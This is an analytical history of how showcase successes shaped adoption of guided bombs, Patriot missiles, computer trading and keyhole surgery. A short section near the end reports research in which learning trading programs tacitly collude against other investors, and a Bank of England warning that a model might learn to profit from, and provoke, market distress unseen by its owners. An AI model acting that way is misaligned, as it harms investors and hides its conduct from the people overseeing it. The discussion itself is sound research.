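In October 1993 the Pentagon completed the Bottom-Up Review, its plan for American forces after the Cold War. The review cited the performance of laser-guided bombs and stealth aircraft in 1991 as a reason for its recommendations on what to buy. The success of these weapons also helped to justify cuts. Bloomgarden and Conetta noted that the review relied heavily on air power to explain how forces about a third smaller than those of 1990 could fight two regional wars at once.

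After the war, the United States invested more in guided weapons and the aircraft to deliver them. It had 229 aircraft in the 1991 war that could deliver laser-guided weapons. GAO expected the Air Force to have about 500 in 1996, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Measure of Airpower* (1998) reported about 450 in service. The armed services had bought or planned to buy more than 300,000 guided munitions of 33 types, for over $58 billion. Air Force plans for another war with Iraq reserved 19 per cent of one class of target types for guided weapons alone in 1995, and nearly 43 per cent by 2002.

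GAO thought that this growth needed more justification. The Pentagon responded by pointing to a study of the best mix of weapons for deep attacks, but the study left out unguided weapons, which had made up 92 per cent of the munitions delivered in 1991. Officials were choosing among guided weapons and had stopped asking whether cheaper unguided ones would sometimes be enough. The burden of proof had shifted without any new evidence about unguided bombs.

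The guided share of munitions rose steeply in later wars, although the published figures do not all measure the same thing. Hallion's figures for Bosnia cover NATO's two-week campaign against Bosnian Serb forces in 1995. For Afghanistan, *Precision Guided Munitions* (Gillespie, 2002) reports the numbers that General Tommy Franks, the American commander, gave the Senate for the first two months of the war.

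| Campaign | Guided share | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | 8% | Tonnage | GAO |
| Bosnia, 1995 | 69% (708 of 1,026) | Number of weapons | Hallion |
| Kosovo, 1999 | About a third of roughly 23,000 | Number of weapons | Commonly cited estimates |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 56% (about 10,000 of 18,000) | Number of weapons | Gillespie |
| Iraq, 2003 | 68% (19,948 of 29,199) | Number of weapons | U.S. Air Force |

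Guided weapons made up less than 10 per cent of the weapons used in 1991 by every count, whether of tonnage or numbers. Their share later fell between Bosnia and Kosovo. Bosnia was a small campaign with few targets, so NATO could use its best weapons on most of them.

A rising share can also give the wrong impression of how many guided weapons armed forces used. StrategyPage, a less authoritative source than the official counts, put the number at about 17,000 in 1991 and 18,467 in 2003. (Its 2003 figure equals the official total without Tomahawk cruise missiles and British weapons.) The number of unguided bombs fell from about 210,000 to 9,251, which is the main reason the guided share rose. But the 2003 war was also much smaller, with about 21,000 combat sorties instead of 70,000. Air forces had come to rely on guidance far more in the sense that guided weapons per combat sortie rose from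 about 0.24 to 0.89, while unguided bombs per sortie fell from 3.0 to 0.45.

The allies had all seen the same success but responded very differently. By Hallion's counts, 98 per cent of the munitions that American aircraft used over Bosnia were guided, compared with 22 per cent (86 of 392) for the other NATO members. Watts writes that analysts in the early 1990s expected long-range precision strike to spread quickly, but that two decades later it was still nearly an American monopoly. He is referring to whole systems of sensors, communications and weapons, which cost far more than the bombs and are harder to organise, so adoption-capacity theory would predict that they spread slowly.

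The war probably sped up a shift toward guided weapons that was already under way in the United States. The Bottom-Up Review is unusually direct evidence of the war's influence, and the number of aircraft able to use guided weapons doubled within a few years. But the collapse of the Soviet Union would have forced the Pentagon to rethink its forces anyway, and satellite navigation made guidance cheaper, so it is hard to say how much of the growth would have happened without the film from Baghdad.

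### Higher stakes

Accurate weapons let commanders attack targets they would previously have left alone. Hallion writes that before the 1991 war allied leaders became "very comfortable" with strikes deep inside major cities, once their briefers assured them that the claimed accuracies were realistic. Some of those leaders probably received stronger assurances than the evidence supported. A miss is more dangerous in a city than in the desert because the bomb may hit a block of flats.

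Bombs that hit their targets can also kill many civilians. On 13 February 1991 guided bombs struck a bunker in Baghdad that American planners had identified as a command post. Several hundred civilians were sheltering inside, and about 400 died. The outcry stopped the bombing of Baghdad for ten days. By then the American commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, had already stopped approving Tomahawk strikes, either because of their cost or because Washington disliked television pictures of daylight attacks on the city centre. Political leaders could therefore still restrain the use of precise weapons, but they later became willing to use them again. The main air attack of March 2003 opened with only guided munitions, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Shock Air Forces Hit Iraq*.

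Governments also began to use bombing on its own to force political concessions. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 11 weeks to make its president, Slobodan Milosevic, withdraw his forces from Kosovo. He did, and no allied airman died in combat. The campaign shows that air power could be enough without a ground invasion, though the threat of one and Russia's failure to support Milosevic may also have influenced him. But bombing from a safe height did not stop Serbian forces from driving hundreds of thousands of Albanians from their homes during the campaign.

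On 7 May 1999 an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on a building in Belgrade that American officials believed was a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency. The building was the Chinese embassy, and the bombs killed three Chinese journalists. US officials later explained that an intelligence officer had used an unsuitable method to estimate the agency's location from street addresses, and that the databases meant to catch such a mistake listed the embassy at an old address. China did not accept this explanation. If it is correct, the bombs hit where the crew aimed them, and more accurate bombs would not have prevented the deaths.

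Gillespie lists two other notorious errors of that campaign, strikes on a passenger train and on a column of Albanian refugees. A guided weapon was already on its way to a bridge when the train came onto it, and pilots mistook the refugees' vehicles for a military convoy. Better guidance would not have prevented either error. Bloomgarden and Conetta had warned in 1994 that even perfect accuracy would not guarantee that "the chosen target is what it is supposed to be". The US military faced a related difficulty in 2026, when it used AI to help find targets.

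The problem is worst when the target is a person. American lawmakers worried about assassination in the 1970s, and in 1981 President Reagan signed an order forbidding government employees to take part in it. Gillespie argues that in practice governments made exceptions when the weapon was a laser-guided bomb rather than a gun. During the 2003 invasion, the US Air Force flew 50 urgent missions against Iraqi leaders. Human Rights Watch investigated that year and concluded that all 50 of the acknowledged attacks on leaders had failed to kill their targets but had killed dozens of civilians. It blamed the practice of locating people by their satellite phones, which was accurate only to within about 100 metres.

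Better bombs could not solve this, because a bomb's accuracy barely affects the total error when the target's location is poorly known. If errors in the target's location and in the bomb's flight are independent, the typical total error is the square root of the sum of their squares. With a location error of 100 metres and a bomb error of 10 metres, the total is √(100² + 10²), or about 100.5 metres. A bomb with no flight error would reduce that only to 100 metres.

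Armed drones dealt with part of the problem, because they can watch a place for hours before firing. From 2001 the United States used them to kill suspected militants, first in Afghanistan and then in countries where it was not openly at war, such as Yemen and Pakistan. Watts describes crews in Nevada using a satellite link to fire at Taliban leaders in Pakistan. Hours of video can show that a man is carrying something, but not always who he is or whether he is a combatant. Guided weapons that had been used against bridges, which are on maps, were now used against people whom an analyst had to identify, and nobody can reverse a mistaken killing.

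### The Patriot missile, a second showcase

The American Patriot missile also became famous in the war. When Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, television showed Patriots launching to intercept them and exploding in the night sky. In February 1991, President George H. W. Bush visited the factory that made Patriot parts and told the workers that Patriots had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds they had engaged.

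The claimed success rate fell with each review. The US Army later put it at about 80 per cent in Saudi Arabia and 50 per cent in Israel, and in 1992 reduced these figures to 70 and 40 per cent. GAO reported that year that strong evidence of a destroyed warhead existed for only about 9 per cent of engagements. The Army had not collected the data needed to tell how many of the other 91 per cent had succeeded. The physicist Theodore Postol and his colleague George Lewis studied news video and argued that the true rate might be close to zero, which the manufacturer and the Army disputed. An Army general explained that "intercepted", in the president's statement, meant only that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths in the sky.

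One undisputed failure came on 25 February 1991, when a Scud killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and the Patriot battery there did not fire. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second but could store the value 0.1 only approximately. After 100 hours of continuous running, the error had grown to about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched the wrong part of the sky. The designers had expected crews to move and restart the system often, but crews guarding a fixed base did not.

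US forces used Patriot again in the 2003 Iraq war, with better missiles and software. The Army credited it with stopping all nine ballistic missiles it engaged. But Patriot batteries also shot down a British Tornado, killing its crew of two, and an American F/A-18, killing the pilot. In both cases the system had misclassified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had been trained to trust the software. It also found that the electronic signals meant to identify friendly aircraft had performed poorly.

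The number of friendly aircraft made such trust especially dangerous. The U.S. Air Force counted 41,404 coalition sorties during the invasion and 19 Iraqi surface-to-surface missile launches, or more than 2,000 friendly flights for each missile. If the software had wrongly flagged one flight in 2,000 as a missile, about half of its alarms would have been false. Patriot's reputation rested on how well it hit missiles, which is little evidence of how well it could avoid firing at aircraft. It is uncertain whether the inflated claims of 1991 contributed to the trust. The time pressure of missile defence is reason enough to automate it, and an army might have done so without any showcase.

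### Does precision make force easier to choose?

Bloomgarden and Conetta asked in 1994 whether cheaper and less risky strikes would tempt governments to fight for goals that had not seemed worth a war before. Gillespie, an Air Force officer writing as a historian, concluded in 2002 that this had happened. He argued that leaders had come to see air strikes as almost free of risk to Americans, and so used them where they would once have relied on diplomacy or sanctions.

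The strongest support comes from Kosovo. CSBA, an American defence research institute, considers it unlikely that NATO would have intervened without weapons that could hit Serbian power while sparing most civilians. Low risk also became a condition for using force. The American national security strategy of 1999 allowed military action for purely humanitarian purposes if, among other things, it entailed "minimal risk to American lives". Guided weapons made this condition much easier to meet, though they did not create it.

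The history of the period only partly supports this argument. The United States invaded Panama in 1989, before the showcase, and sent ground troops to Somalia in 1992 and Haiti in 1994, where the ability to bomb precisely was not the main reason to intervene. It did not intervene to stop the genocide in Rwanda in 1994, although it had many guided bombs. The end of the Cold War could by itself explain much of the increase in American interventions, because it removed the danger that a small war might lead to a nuclear one. Guided weapons probably influenced how governments intervened more than how often, though Kosovo is the best candidate for a war that would not have happened without them.

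Precise weapons can also make a military campaign harder to sustain, because they raise expectations. Even modest civilian casualties in Serbia tested the commitment of several NATO members, according to CSBA. Some commanders worried about these expectations more than the politicians did. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who ran the air campaign, complained that politicians needed to understand that it would not be "clean", and General Anthony Zinni feared that people now expected no casualties and perfect execution. This fits the idea that a display convinces distant viewers more than the people who work with the technology. One exception was the Air Force's chief of staff, who told the Senate in 1993 that bombing Serbian positions around Sarajevo would involve virtually no risk to American pilots.

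Defenders of guided weapons reply that each strike now does less harm. Hallion quotes an Iraqi battalion commander who said that bombing had destroyed nearly all of his unit's vehicles but killed only one of his soldiers. Gillespie cites an estimate that only 20 of the 23,000 munitions used over Yugoslavia caused civilian casualties. That estimate is almost certainly too low, since Human Rights Watch documented about 90 incidents that killed around 500 civilians in total. But 500 deaths in 11 weeks of bombing is still far fewer than in the air wars of the 1940s, when a single raid could kill tens of thousands.

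Counts of immediate deaths can also leave out much of the harm. In 1991 allied aircraft hit Iraq's power stations accurately enough to collapse the national grid. Bloomgarden and Conetta cite an estimate by a Harvard School of Public Health team that 70,000 to 90,000 civilians died after the war, mainly because there was no electricity for clean water and sewage treatment. Such estimates are uncertain, and the war and sanctions did other damage at the same time, but a study of bomb craters would not count these deaths.

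Both sides of the argument can be right, because total harm is the number of strikes multiplied by the average harm of each. If guidance cuts the harm per strike by three-quarters, total harm still rises when governments carry out more than four times as many strikes. The effect also depends on whether a guided strike replaces an unguided raid, which would have done more harm, or a negotiation, which would have done less.

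Drone strikes should be the best test of this, since many happened where the United States would probably not have sent bombers or troops. In 2016 the US Director of National Intelligence reported that 473 strikes outside active war zones between 2009 and 2015 had killed between 64 and 116 civilians. Independent groups' estimates for the same period ranged from about 200 to just over 900. The average was therefore between one civilian death for every seven strikes and nearly two for every strike.

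## How did computer trading spread, and did a showcase drive it?

Software took over most share trading in the United States without a showcase as famous as the bombing film from Baghdad. The closest was an experiment that four IBM researchers published in August 2001, in which trading programs made more money than people. It made news around the world, and De Luca traces the academic roots of the industry's trading software to it in *Why Robots Failed*. But the experiment is unlikely to explain most of the change, because exchanges had been automating since the 1970s.

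IBM's programs traded in a continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers can post a price at any time or accept one posted by the other side. Most of the world's large financial markets work this way.

### From carrying orders to making decisions

In algorithmic trading, software decides the timing, price or size of orders. Early systems made none of these decisions. In 1976 the New York Stock Exchange introduced its Designated Order Turnaround system (DOT), which carried small orders electronically from brokers' offices to the trading floor. A specialist, the dealer responsible for trading in that share, still completed the trade, so if DOT broke down, orders arrived late.

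Software later began splitting large orders. A pension fund with a million shares to sell will sell them in small pieces, because offering them all at once would push the price down before the sale was complete. One common kind of program follows the market's usual daily pattern of trading. If 8 per cent of a day's trading normally happens in the first half-hour, the program sells 80,000 shares in that time, and the fund's average price is close to the market's. A person still decides what to sell, but the program sets the timing, and it can do harm by selling too fast.

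Market making gives software more discretion. A market maker offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and it earns the difference, called the spread. It loses money if the price moves before it can change its quotes. Suppose a share's value rises from $10.00 to $10.05 while a slow market maker still offers to sell at $10.01. A faster trader can buy at that price and gain four cents per share. Every market maker therefore needs to be about as fast as the traders around it, whether or not there has been a showcase success.

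Well before 2001, some firms let software react to prices without human involvement. Christopher Steiner's *Automate This* (2012) describes how Thomas Peterffy's trading firm connected a computer directly to a Nasdaq terminal in 1987. When Nasdaq insisted that orders be entered through the keyboard, the firm's engineers built a machine that pressed the keys. *Too Fast Too Furious*, by Cartlidge, Szostek and colleagues, describes how by the 2000s high-frequency traders were repeatedly buying shares and selling them a second or two later for a few cents' profit. Nobody can approve such trades one by one, so people set limits in advance. A faulty program can repeat its error thousands of times before anyone stops it.

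By 2011, commonly quoted estimates put software's share of trading near 50 per cent on the major European stock exchanges and 75 per cent on the American ones. These figures come from Foresight's *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*, a review for a British government project. The review found very little research on how people and programs affected each other in the same market, even though such markets handled billions of dollars a day.

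### The IBM experiment

In *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction*, Das, Hanson and colleagues (2001) put people and programs into one such market for the first time, using a design that the economist Vernon Smith introduced in 1962. Each buyer has a secret limit on what they may pay for a unit, and each seller has a secret minimum price. A buyer with a limit of $2.00 who pays $1.80 earns 20 cents.

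One of the two strategies was Zero-Intelligence Plus (ZIP), which Dave Cliff had invented at Hewlett-Packard. A ZIP buyer has a target profit margin, which it adjusts after each event in the market. It bids less if others are trading at prices below its own bid, and more if sellers are rejecting bids higher than its own.

The other strategy was a modified version of an algorithm by the economists Steven Gjerstad and John Dickhaut. It estimates from recent trading the probability that a seller will accept a bid at price p:

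f(p) = (accepted bids at or below p + offers at or below p) ÷ (accepted bids at or below p + offers at or below p + rejected bids at or above p)

The program then chooses the price p that maximizes its expected profit, f(p) × (limit − p), where f(p) is the estimated chance that a bid at p succeeds. For example, a program buying with a limit of 200 might estimate a 90 per cent chance of success at 150, 60 per cent at 120 and 30 per cent at 100. The expected profits are 45, 48 and 30, so it bids 120.

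Both programs could calculate far faster than people, so the IBM team made them pause between actions. In five of the six sessions, the programs paused for about a second but resumed early whenever somebody posted a price or made a trade. In the other session, they paused for about five seconds and resumed early only for trades.

The programs won every session. Their average efficiency was 102.6 per cent, according to Foresight, compared with 87.6 per cent for people. Efficiency is a trader's profit as a percentage of what it would have earned if every trade had happened at the equilibrium price, where supply matches demand, so a score above 100 means the programs profited from other traders' mistakes. Their raw profits were 41 per cent higher than people's, but the two sets of figures together suggest that the people had less profit available to them. Relative to what was available, the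 programs earned about 17 per cent more, which is the fairer comparison. The Register's story, which Smith reposted in *Robots learn greed is good*, put the programs' lead at 7 per cent and described their opponents as some of New York's sharpest operators.

The success was real but came on a narrow task. Each trader knew exactly what every unit was worth to it, and nobody had to judge a company's prospects or risk holding shares while the price fell. Das and colleagues also found that prices stayed far from equilibrium when people and programs traded together, although earlier markets with only people or only programs had settled close to it. This was arguably the more important result for anyone running a real exchange, since real markets would contain both for years. But the paper also suggested that machine superiority could have an effect "measured in billions of dollars annually", a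 phrase that De Luca and Cliff quote and call memorable in *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction, Redux*.

### What later tests found

Nobody published a replication of IBM's experiment for almost ten years. A researcher who co-wrote the Foresight review went through more than 150 papers that cited IBM's and found only one other team that had tested people against programs, using a different algorithm to answer a different question. Cost was probably part of the reason, since a laboratory of this kind was expensive in 2001.

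De Luca and Cliff eventually built one from cheap laptops. In their first four sessions, each with six people and six programs, the programs earned about 22 per cent more than the people. De Luca and Cliff's *Human-Agent Auction Interactions* (2011) added a newer strategy called Adaptive-Aggressive (AA) and reported an average lead of 20 per cent over nine sessions. The lead ranged from 9 per cent for ZIP to 27 per cent for AA. These results support IBM's, although none of the people had professional experience of electronic trading.

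The programs' advantage disappeared when researchers made the market more realistic. In Smith's design, everyone receives new units to trade at the start of each short "day". For the Foresight review, De Luca, Cliff and two colleagues instead supplied orders gradually throughout a 20-minute session. Across ten sessions, some with finance professionals and some with students, people achieved an average efficiency of 95 per cent and programs 90 per cent. The review suggested that IBM's result might have come from its experimental design.

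That conclusion was too strong, because the programs had two handicaps. They could work on only one order at a time, while people could have several open at once. AA also had a fault that made it accept the other side's best price too readily. Its inventor meant it to do so when the gap between the best bid and the best offer was below 1 per cent of their average, but the researchers' version did so below 15 per cent. If the best bid was 190 and the best offer 210, a gap of 10 per cent, the faulty program would buy at 210 instead of waiting for a lower price.

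De Luca tested both handicaps in 24 ten-minute sessions with economics students in Madrid, six for each combination:

| | Accepts a gap below 1% | Accepts a gap below 15% |
|---|---|---|
| One order at a time | Programs did better (weak evidence) | People did better |
| Several orders at once | Programs did better | No clear difference |

People beat the programs only when the programs had both handicaps. But the 2001 headlines left out two details that decided the result, so an institution that bought software because of the headlines could easily have ended up with the losing version.

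The programs' speed also mattered. Cartlidge and colleagues ran seven sessions with 42 people in total. In some, the programs acted every tenth of a second, and in others every ten seconds. The market as a whole was more efficient with slow programs (96.0 per cent against 93.6). The programs did about equally well at either speed, but people's efficiency fell from 96.3 to 90.6 per cent when their opponents were fast. The researchers suspect that people could take slow programs into account but were confused by fast ones or ignored them. The result is only suggestive, because there were few sessions and they took place before De Luca corrected AA's fault.

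Tests of programs against one another have also undermined the idea of a best strategy. Cliff had co-written a 2008 paper presenting AA as dominant, but in 2019 he ran more than 3.4 million simulated market sessions and found that AA's success depended on which other strategies were present. Overall, ZIP routinely beat AA, and so did a trivial program that just improved on the best current price by a penny. In *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate*, Snashall and Cliff (2019) retested AA in the simple conditions where it had first succeeded. Over more than a million sessions, compared with fewer than 30,000 in the original work, an IBM strategy from 2002, GDX, consistently outperformed it.

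GDX did not hold first place for long. Most simulators had paused the market while a program calculated, so slow programs were at no disadvantage. Rollins and Cliff (2020), in *Which Trading Agent is Best?*, kept the market running, so prices could change before a slow program responded. ZIP now came first, AA second, and GDX last, behind a program that chose its prices at random.

### Did the experiment lead to adoption?

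The main changes in American share trading do not follow the pattern expected if a showcase had driven them. In that case, trading firms should have automated faster after August 2001, especially in tasks like the one in the experiment.

| Date | Change | Why it favoured software |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | DOT starts carrying orders to the New York floor | Brokers could send orders electronically |
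| 1997 | New rules make dealers show customers' better prices | Electronic trading networks could compete with dealers |
| By April 2001 | Share prices move from sixteenths of a dollar to cents | Prices changed more often and large orders needed more splitting |
| August 2001 | IBM presents its experiment | Programs beat people in a laboratory |
| 2003 | The New York Stock Exchange automates its quotes | Programs could see new prices immediately |
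| 2005–2007 | Rules protect only quotes that traders can reach automatically | Slow trading floors lost business |

Decimal prices had a particularly direct effect. The smallest gap between the buying and selling price fell from 6.25 cents to one cent. This could greatly reduce what dealers earned on each trade, which gave them a strong reason to cut costs. Orders were also spread over more prices, so fewer shares were available at each. A fund that could once sell 5,000 shares at a single price now had to sell them at several, and it made sense to let a program do it. American markets had finished switching to decimal prices four months before IBM presented its results.

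The later rules rewarded speed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, reported in 2010 that the New York Stock Exchange had cut its average time to complete a small order from 10.1 seconds in January 2005 to 0.7 seconds in October 2009. Over the same period, its share of trading in its own listed companies fell from 79 to 25 per cent as electronic rivals took its business. Losing that much business was reason enough to automate, with or without a successful experiment.

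There is no well-documented case of a bank or exchange giving IBM's result as its reason for adopting trading software. This is fairly good evidence that the result didn't drive the decisions of exchanges and regulators, which explain their decisions in public. It is weaker evidence about banks, because the details of their trading programs are closely guarded secrets, as Snashall and Cliff note. A bank might have hired IBM's researchers or copied their methods without saying so.

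The experiment did help people sell trading technology. Newswire's *Trading Robots Outperform Humans?*, a press release for a firm that sold algorithmic trading, mentioned it alongside DOT as part of the field's history. IBM itself sold technology to banks. In September 2006 it published a white paper predicting that 90 per cent of trading jobs would be obsolete within ten years, according to Information Age. But WatersTechnology's *Rise of the Machines* gives the paper's title as "Tackling Latency: The Algorithmic Arms Race", so five years after the experiment, IBM's own pitch was about reducing delay to be faster than rivals.

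Foresight describes a similar order of events for ZIP. Cliff had not intended it for real markets. Its simplicity attracted interest after firms had already begun competing on speed, and that competition made the research useful.

The experiment therefore probably had little effect on how quickly computer trading spread. It may have made some executives more receptive or brought researchers a few more job offers. Electronic exchanges, decimal prices, new rules and competition for speed explain the timing much better, and three of them were well under way before anyone had heard of the result. Computer trading is mainly useful as a comparison, since it shows that a technology can move quickly into riskier work without a showcase success when competitors force one another to adopt it.

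### Cheaper trading

Adoption also brought benefits. Comparing shares that attract a lot of algorithmic trading with shares that don't is a poor way to measure them, because traders may use programs more in shares that are already cheap to trade. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) avoids this problem by using a natural experiment. Until 2003, clerks on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange entered new quotes by hand. The exchange then introduced software that published them automatically, starting with a few shares in January and reaching all of them by the end of May. Automatic quotes made algorithmic trading easier, and different shares got them at different times for reasons unrelated to day-to-day changes in their trading costs.

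The researchers measured algorithmic activity by the number of electronic messages per $100 of trading. For large companies' shares, more of it led to narrower spreads, so investors paid less to trade. Quotes also reflected new information sooner, and market makers lost less to better-informed traders. The savings on any one trade are tiny, but they add up for a pension fund that trades for years. Cutting trading costs by a hundredth of a percentage point, for example, would save the fund $100 on every $1 million order.

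The study found no reliable effect for smaller companies. For a while, the traders who supplied the quotes also kept some of the gains as higher profits. The researchers noted that the market had been calm and generally rising, so it was unclear whether programs would supply liquidity just as well in a falling market.

This evidence does not contradict the laboratory finding that slow programs made for better markets, because Cartlidge and colleagues measured what happened to people who traded by hand against much faster opponents. Most large investors in real markets use software themselves, or pay a broker who does, so they get the lower costs without having to compete on speed.

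### October 1987: everyone sells by the same rule

Portfolio insurance was a method of limiting losses on a large holding of shares. The investor sells some shares, or contracts tied to a share index, whenever prices fall, and buys when they rise. In one simple version:

amount in shares = m × (value of the portfolio − floor)

The floor is the value below which the portfolio must not fall, and m is a fixed multiple. Take a $100 million portfolio with a floor of $90 million and a multiple of five. It holds $50 million in shares. If shares drop by 10 per cent, the portfolio loses $5 million and is worth $95 million. The rule now allows only $25 million in shares, so the fund sells $20 million of the $45 million it has left. If that selling helps push prices down by another 5 per cent, the fund must sell a further $5 million.

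Portfolio insurance works well for a single fund in a large market, because the fund's sales hardly move the price. By October 1987 investors were using it on $60 billion to $90 billion of shares. The Brady Commission, a presidential task force that investigated the crash, found that after a 10 per cent fall in mid-October the formulas required at least $12 billion of sales. By the end of Friday 16 October, funds had made less than $4 billion of them. Other traders knew that more selling was coming and tried to sell first.

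On Monday 19 October portfolio insurers sold about $4 billion of index futures, which are contracts on the future value of a share index. That was over 40 per cent of trading in those futures, excluding trades by dealers on the floor. The futures in Chicago became cheaper than the shares in New York. Other traders, who profit from such gaps, bought the futures and sold the shares, often through DOT, which spread the selling from Chicago to New York. DOT's printers could not keep up with the orders, and traders lost track of prices. The Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by 22.6 per cent that day, still its largest one-day percentage drop.

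The formulas gave the right instructions as long as someone would buy at close to the last price. The economist Sanford Grossman argued in 1988 that the method also hid how widely it was used. When investors buy options as insurance, they push up the price of options, and others can tell from the price that many people intend to sell if the market falls. They can't tell this when the plans to sell are formulas in fund managers' computers.

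Portfolio insurance was not the whole cause of the crash. The economist Richard Roll found that all 23 national markets he examined fell in October 1987, 19 of them by more than 20 per cent. Most of these markets had little or no portfolio insurance. People also made many of the sales by hand, so the crash was as much a failure of a shared trading rule as of automation.

### May 2010: volume without buyers

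On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent in minutes and recovered almost as fast. According to a joint report published that September by the SEC and the futures regulator, a fund company started a program at 2.32 p.m. to sell 75,000 index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Limiting sales to a share of volume is normally a sensible precaution, because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers.

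High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts. They prefer not to hold much for long, so they soon began to sell, mostly to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holding by only about 200. These trades counted as volume, so the selling program sped up, even though they had added no buyers who wanted to keep the contracts.

The futures price fell by 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds. The exchange's safety system then stopped trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover when trading resumed. But the trouble in the shares themselves got worse. Many firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved strangely, to avoid trading on bad data. So many paused at once that the only quotes left for some shares were placeholders, such as one cent or $100,000, which market makers posted to meet a duty to quote and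 never expected anyone to accept. Incoming orders were filled at those prices automatically. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from the shares' earlier prices.

In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found from records of individual trades that high-frequency traders had not changed their behaviour when prices fell. Regulators had blamed the selling program, which accounted for only 1.3 per cent of that day's trading in the contract, but the Chicago futures exchange disputed this. US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and said this had contributed to the fall. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but how much he contributed remains uncertain. Under any of these accounts, the crash could have happened without any program malfunctioning.

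### August 2012: one old program on one server

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The SEC's order against the company, published the next year, describes the failure in detail.

1. Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. Power Peg broke a customer's order into small ones and kept sending them until a counter showed that the order was complete.
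2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the system. This was fine for the functions in use, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In July 2012 engineers wrote new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to start. The new code reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg.
4. A technician copied the new code to seven of eight servers and missed the last one. Knight had no rule that a second person should check.
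5. When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the signal correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which sent orders without end because the counter no longer reached it.
6. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers. This switched on Power Peg there too.

Before the market opened, Knight's system sent 97 automatic emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error, but Knight had not set them up as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The system then turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Exchanges cancelled the trades in a few stocks and let the rest stand. Knight needed $400 million from outside investors to survive, and a competitor merged with it the following year.

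Knight differs from the other two cases because part of its software was broken. Even so, reusing a signal, moving a counter and undoing a recent change are ordinary engineering decisions, and the servers ran their code as written. A test of the new code alone would have passed. The danger came from combining it with code that everyone had forgotten, in a system that traded so fast that a small mistake caused a loss larger than the company could bear.

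### AI models as traders

Most of the programs described so far follow rules that people wrote. Since 2025 researchers have been testing general-purpose language models as traders, and one of the tests could have become a showcase. In Alpha Arena, a public contest in October and November 2025, six leading models each received $10,000 of real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. Two made a profit and four lost heavily. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, lost more than 60 per cent of its money. A bank can learn little from these results, because a single run of about two weeks in a volatile market mostly measures luck, and much stronger models have since replaced all six.

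*LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested 21 models on live prices for 50 days. Models that people rated highly in general conversation did not earn more. Alejandro Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025) put models into a simulated stock market and found that they followed their assigned strategies even when this lost money. He warned that many traders giving similar instructions to the same few models could make the same trades at the same time. This would repeat the problem of 1987 and be harder to spot, because the investors would not know they were using the same rule.

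Programs that learn by trial and error may also end up colluding. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji let several of them trade in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate, but they often settled on trading cautiously, which kept profits high at other investors' expense. In some markets, each program learned that aggressive trading by one led to aggressive trading by all. In noisier markets, a program that tried an aggressive trade and had bad luck would drop that strategy permanently, and once all of them had done so, none competed hard. A bank that tested one such program alone would see good profits and no sign of collusion.

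In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, raised a more worrying possibility. A model that learns to make money might learn that it earns most when markets are in distress, and then trade in ways that make distress more likely. Unlike in the failures at Knight and in 1987, the program would profit from the damage, so an owner looking at its profits would see no reason to switch it off.

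## What happened after showcase successes in surgery, nuclear power, naval drones and quiz-playing AI?

Computer trading spread quickly without a showcase success. Keyhole surgery, nuclear power, the X-47B drone and IBM's Watson each had a success that impressed outsiders, but the outcomes range from an operation that surgeons now perform routinely to a combat aircraft that the US Navy never built.

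### Keyhole gallbladder surgery

Surgeons used to remove a gallbladder through a long cut below the ribs. In keyhole surgery, the surgeon pumps gas into the abdomen, passes a camera and thin instruments through a few small cuts, and operates while watching a screen. The German surgeon Erich Mühe removed a gallbladder this way in 1985, but his colleagues took little notice. French surgeons began doing the operation in 1987, and in 1989 one of them, Jacques Périssat, drew crowds when he showed a film of it at a meeting of American surgeons. By 1992 about 80 per cent of gallbladder removals in the United States were keyhole operations, up from almost none four years earlier.

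No earlier trend accounts for a change that fast. Patients asked for the new operation, and hospitals that could not offer it risked losing them. *Can bile duct injuries be prevented?* lists the operation's benefits as less pain, a short hospital stay and a rapid return to normal activity. Researchers who later pooled the randomised trials found that keyhole patients went home about three days sooner and recovered about three weeks sooner than patients with the traditional cut.

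Some of that benefit may have come from the smaller cuts rather than the camera. In the mid-1990s, surgeons in Sheffield randomly assigned 200 patients to keyhole surgery or to open surgery through a small cut, and gave everyone identical dressings so that patients and nurses could not tell which operation each patient had had. The two groups spent about the same time in hospital and off work. Open surgery through a small cut looked much less impressive on film, but it was quicker and cheaper.

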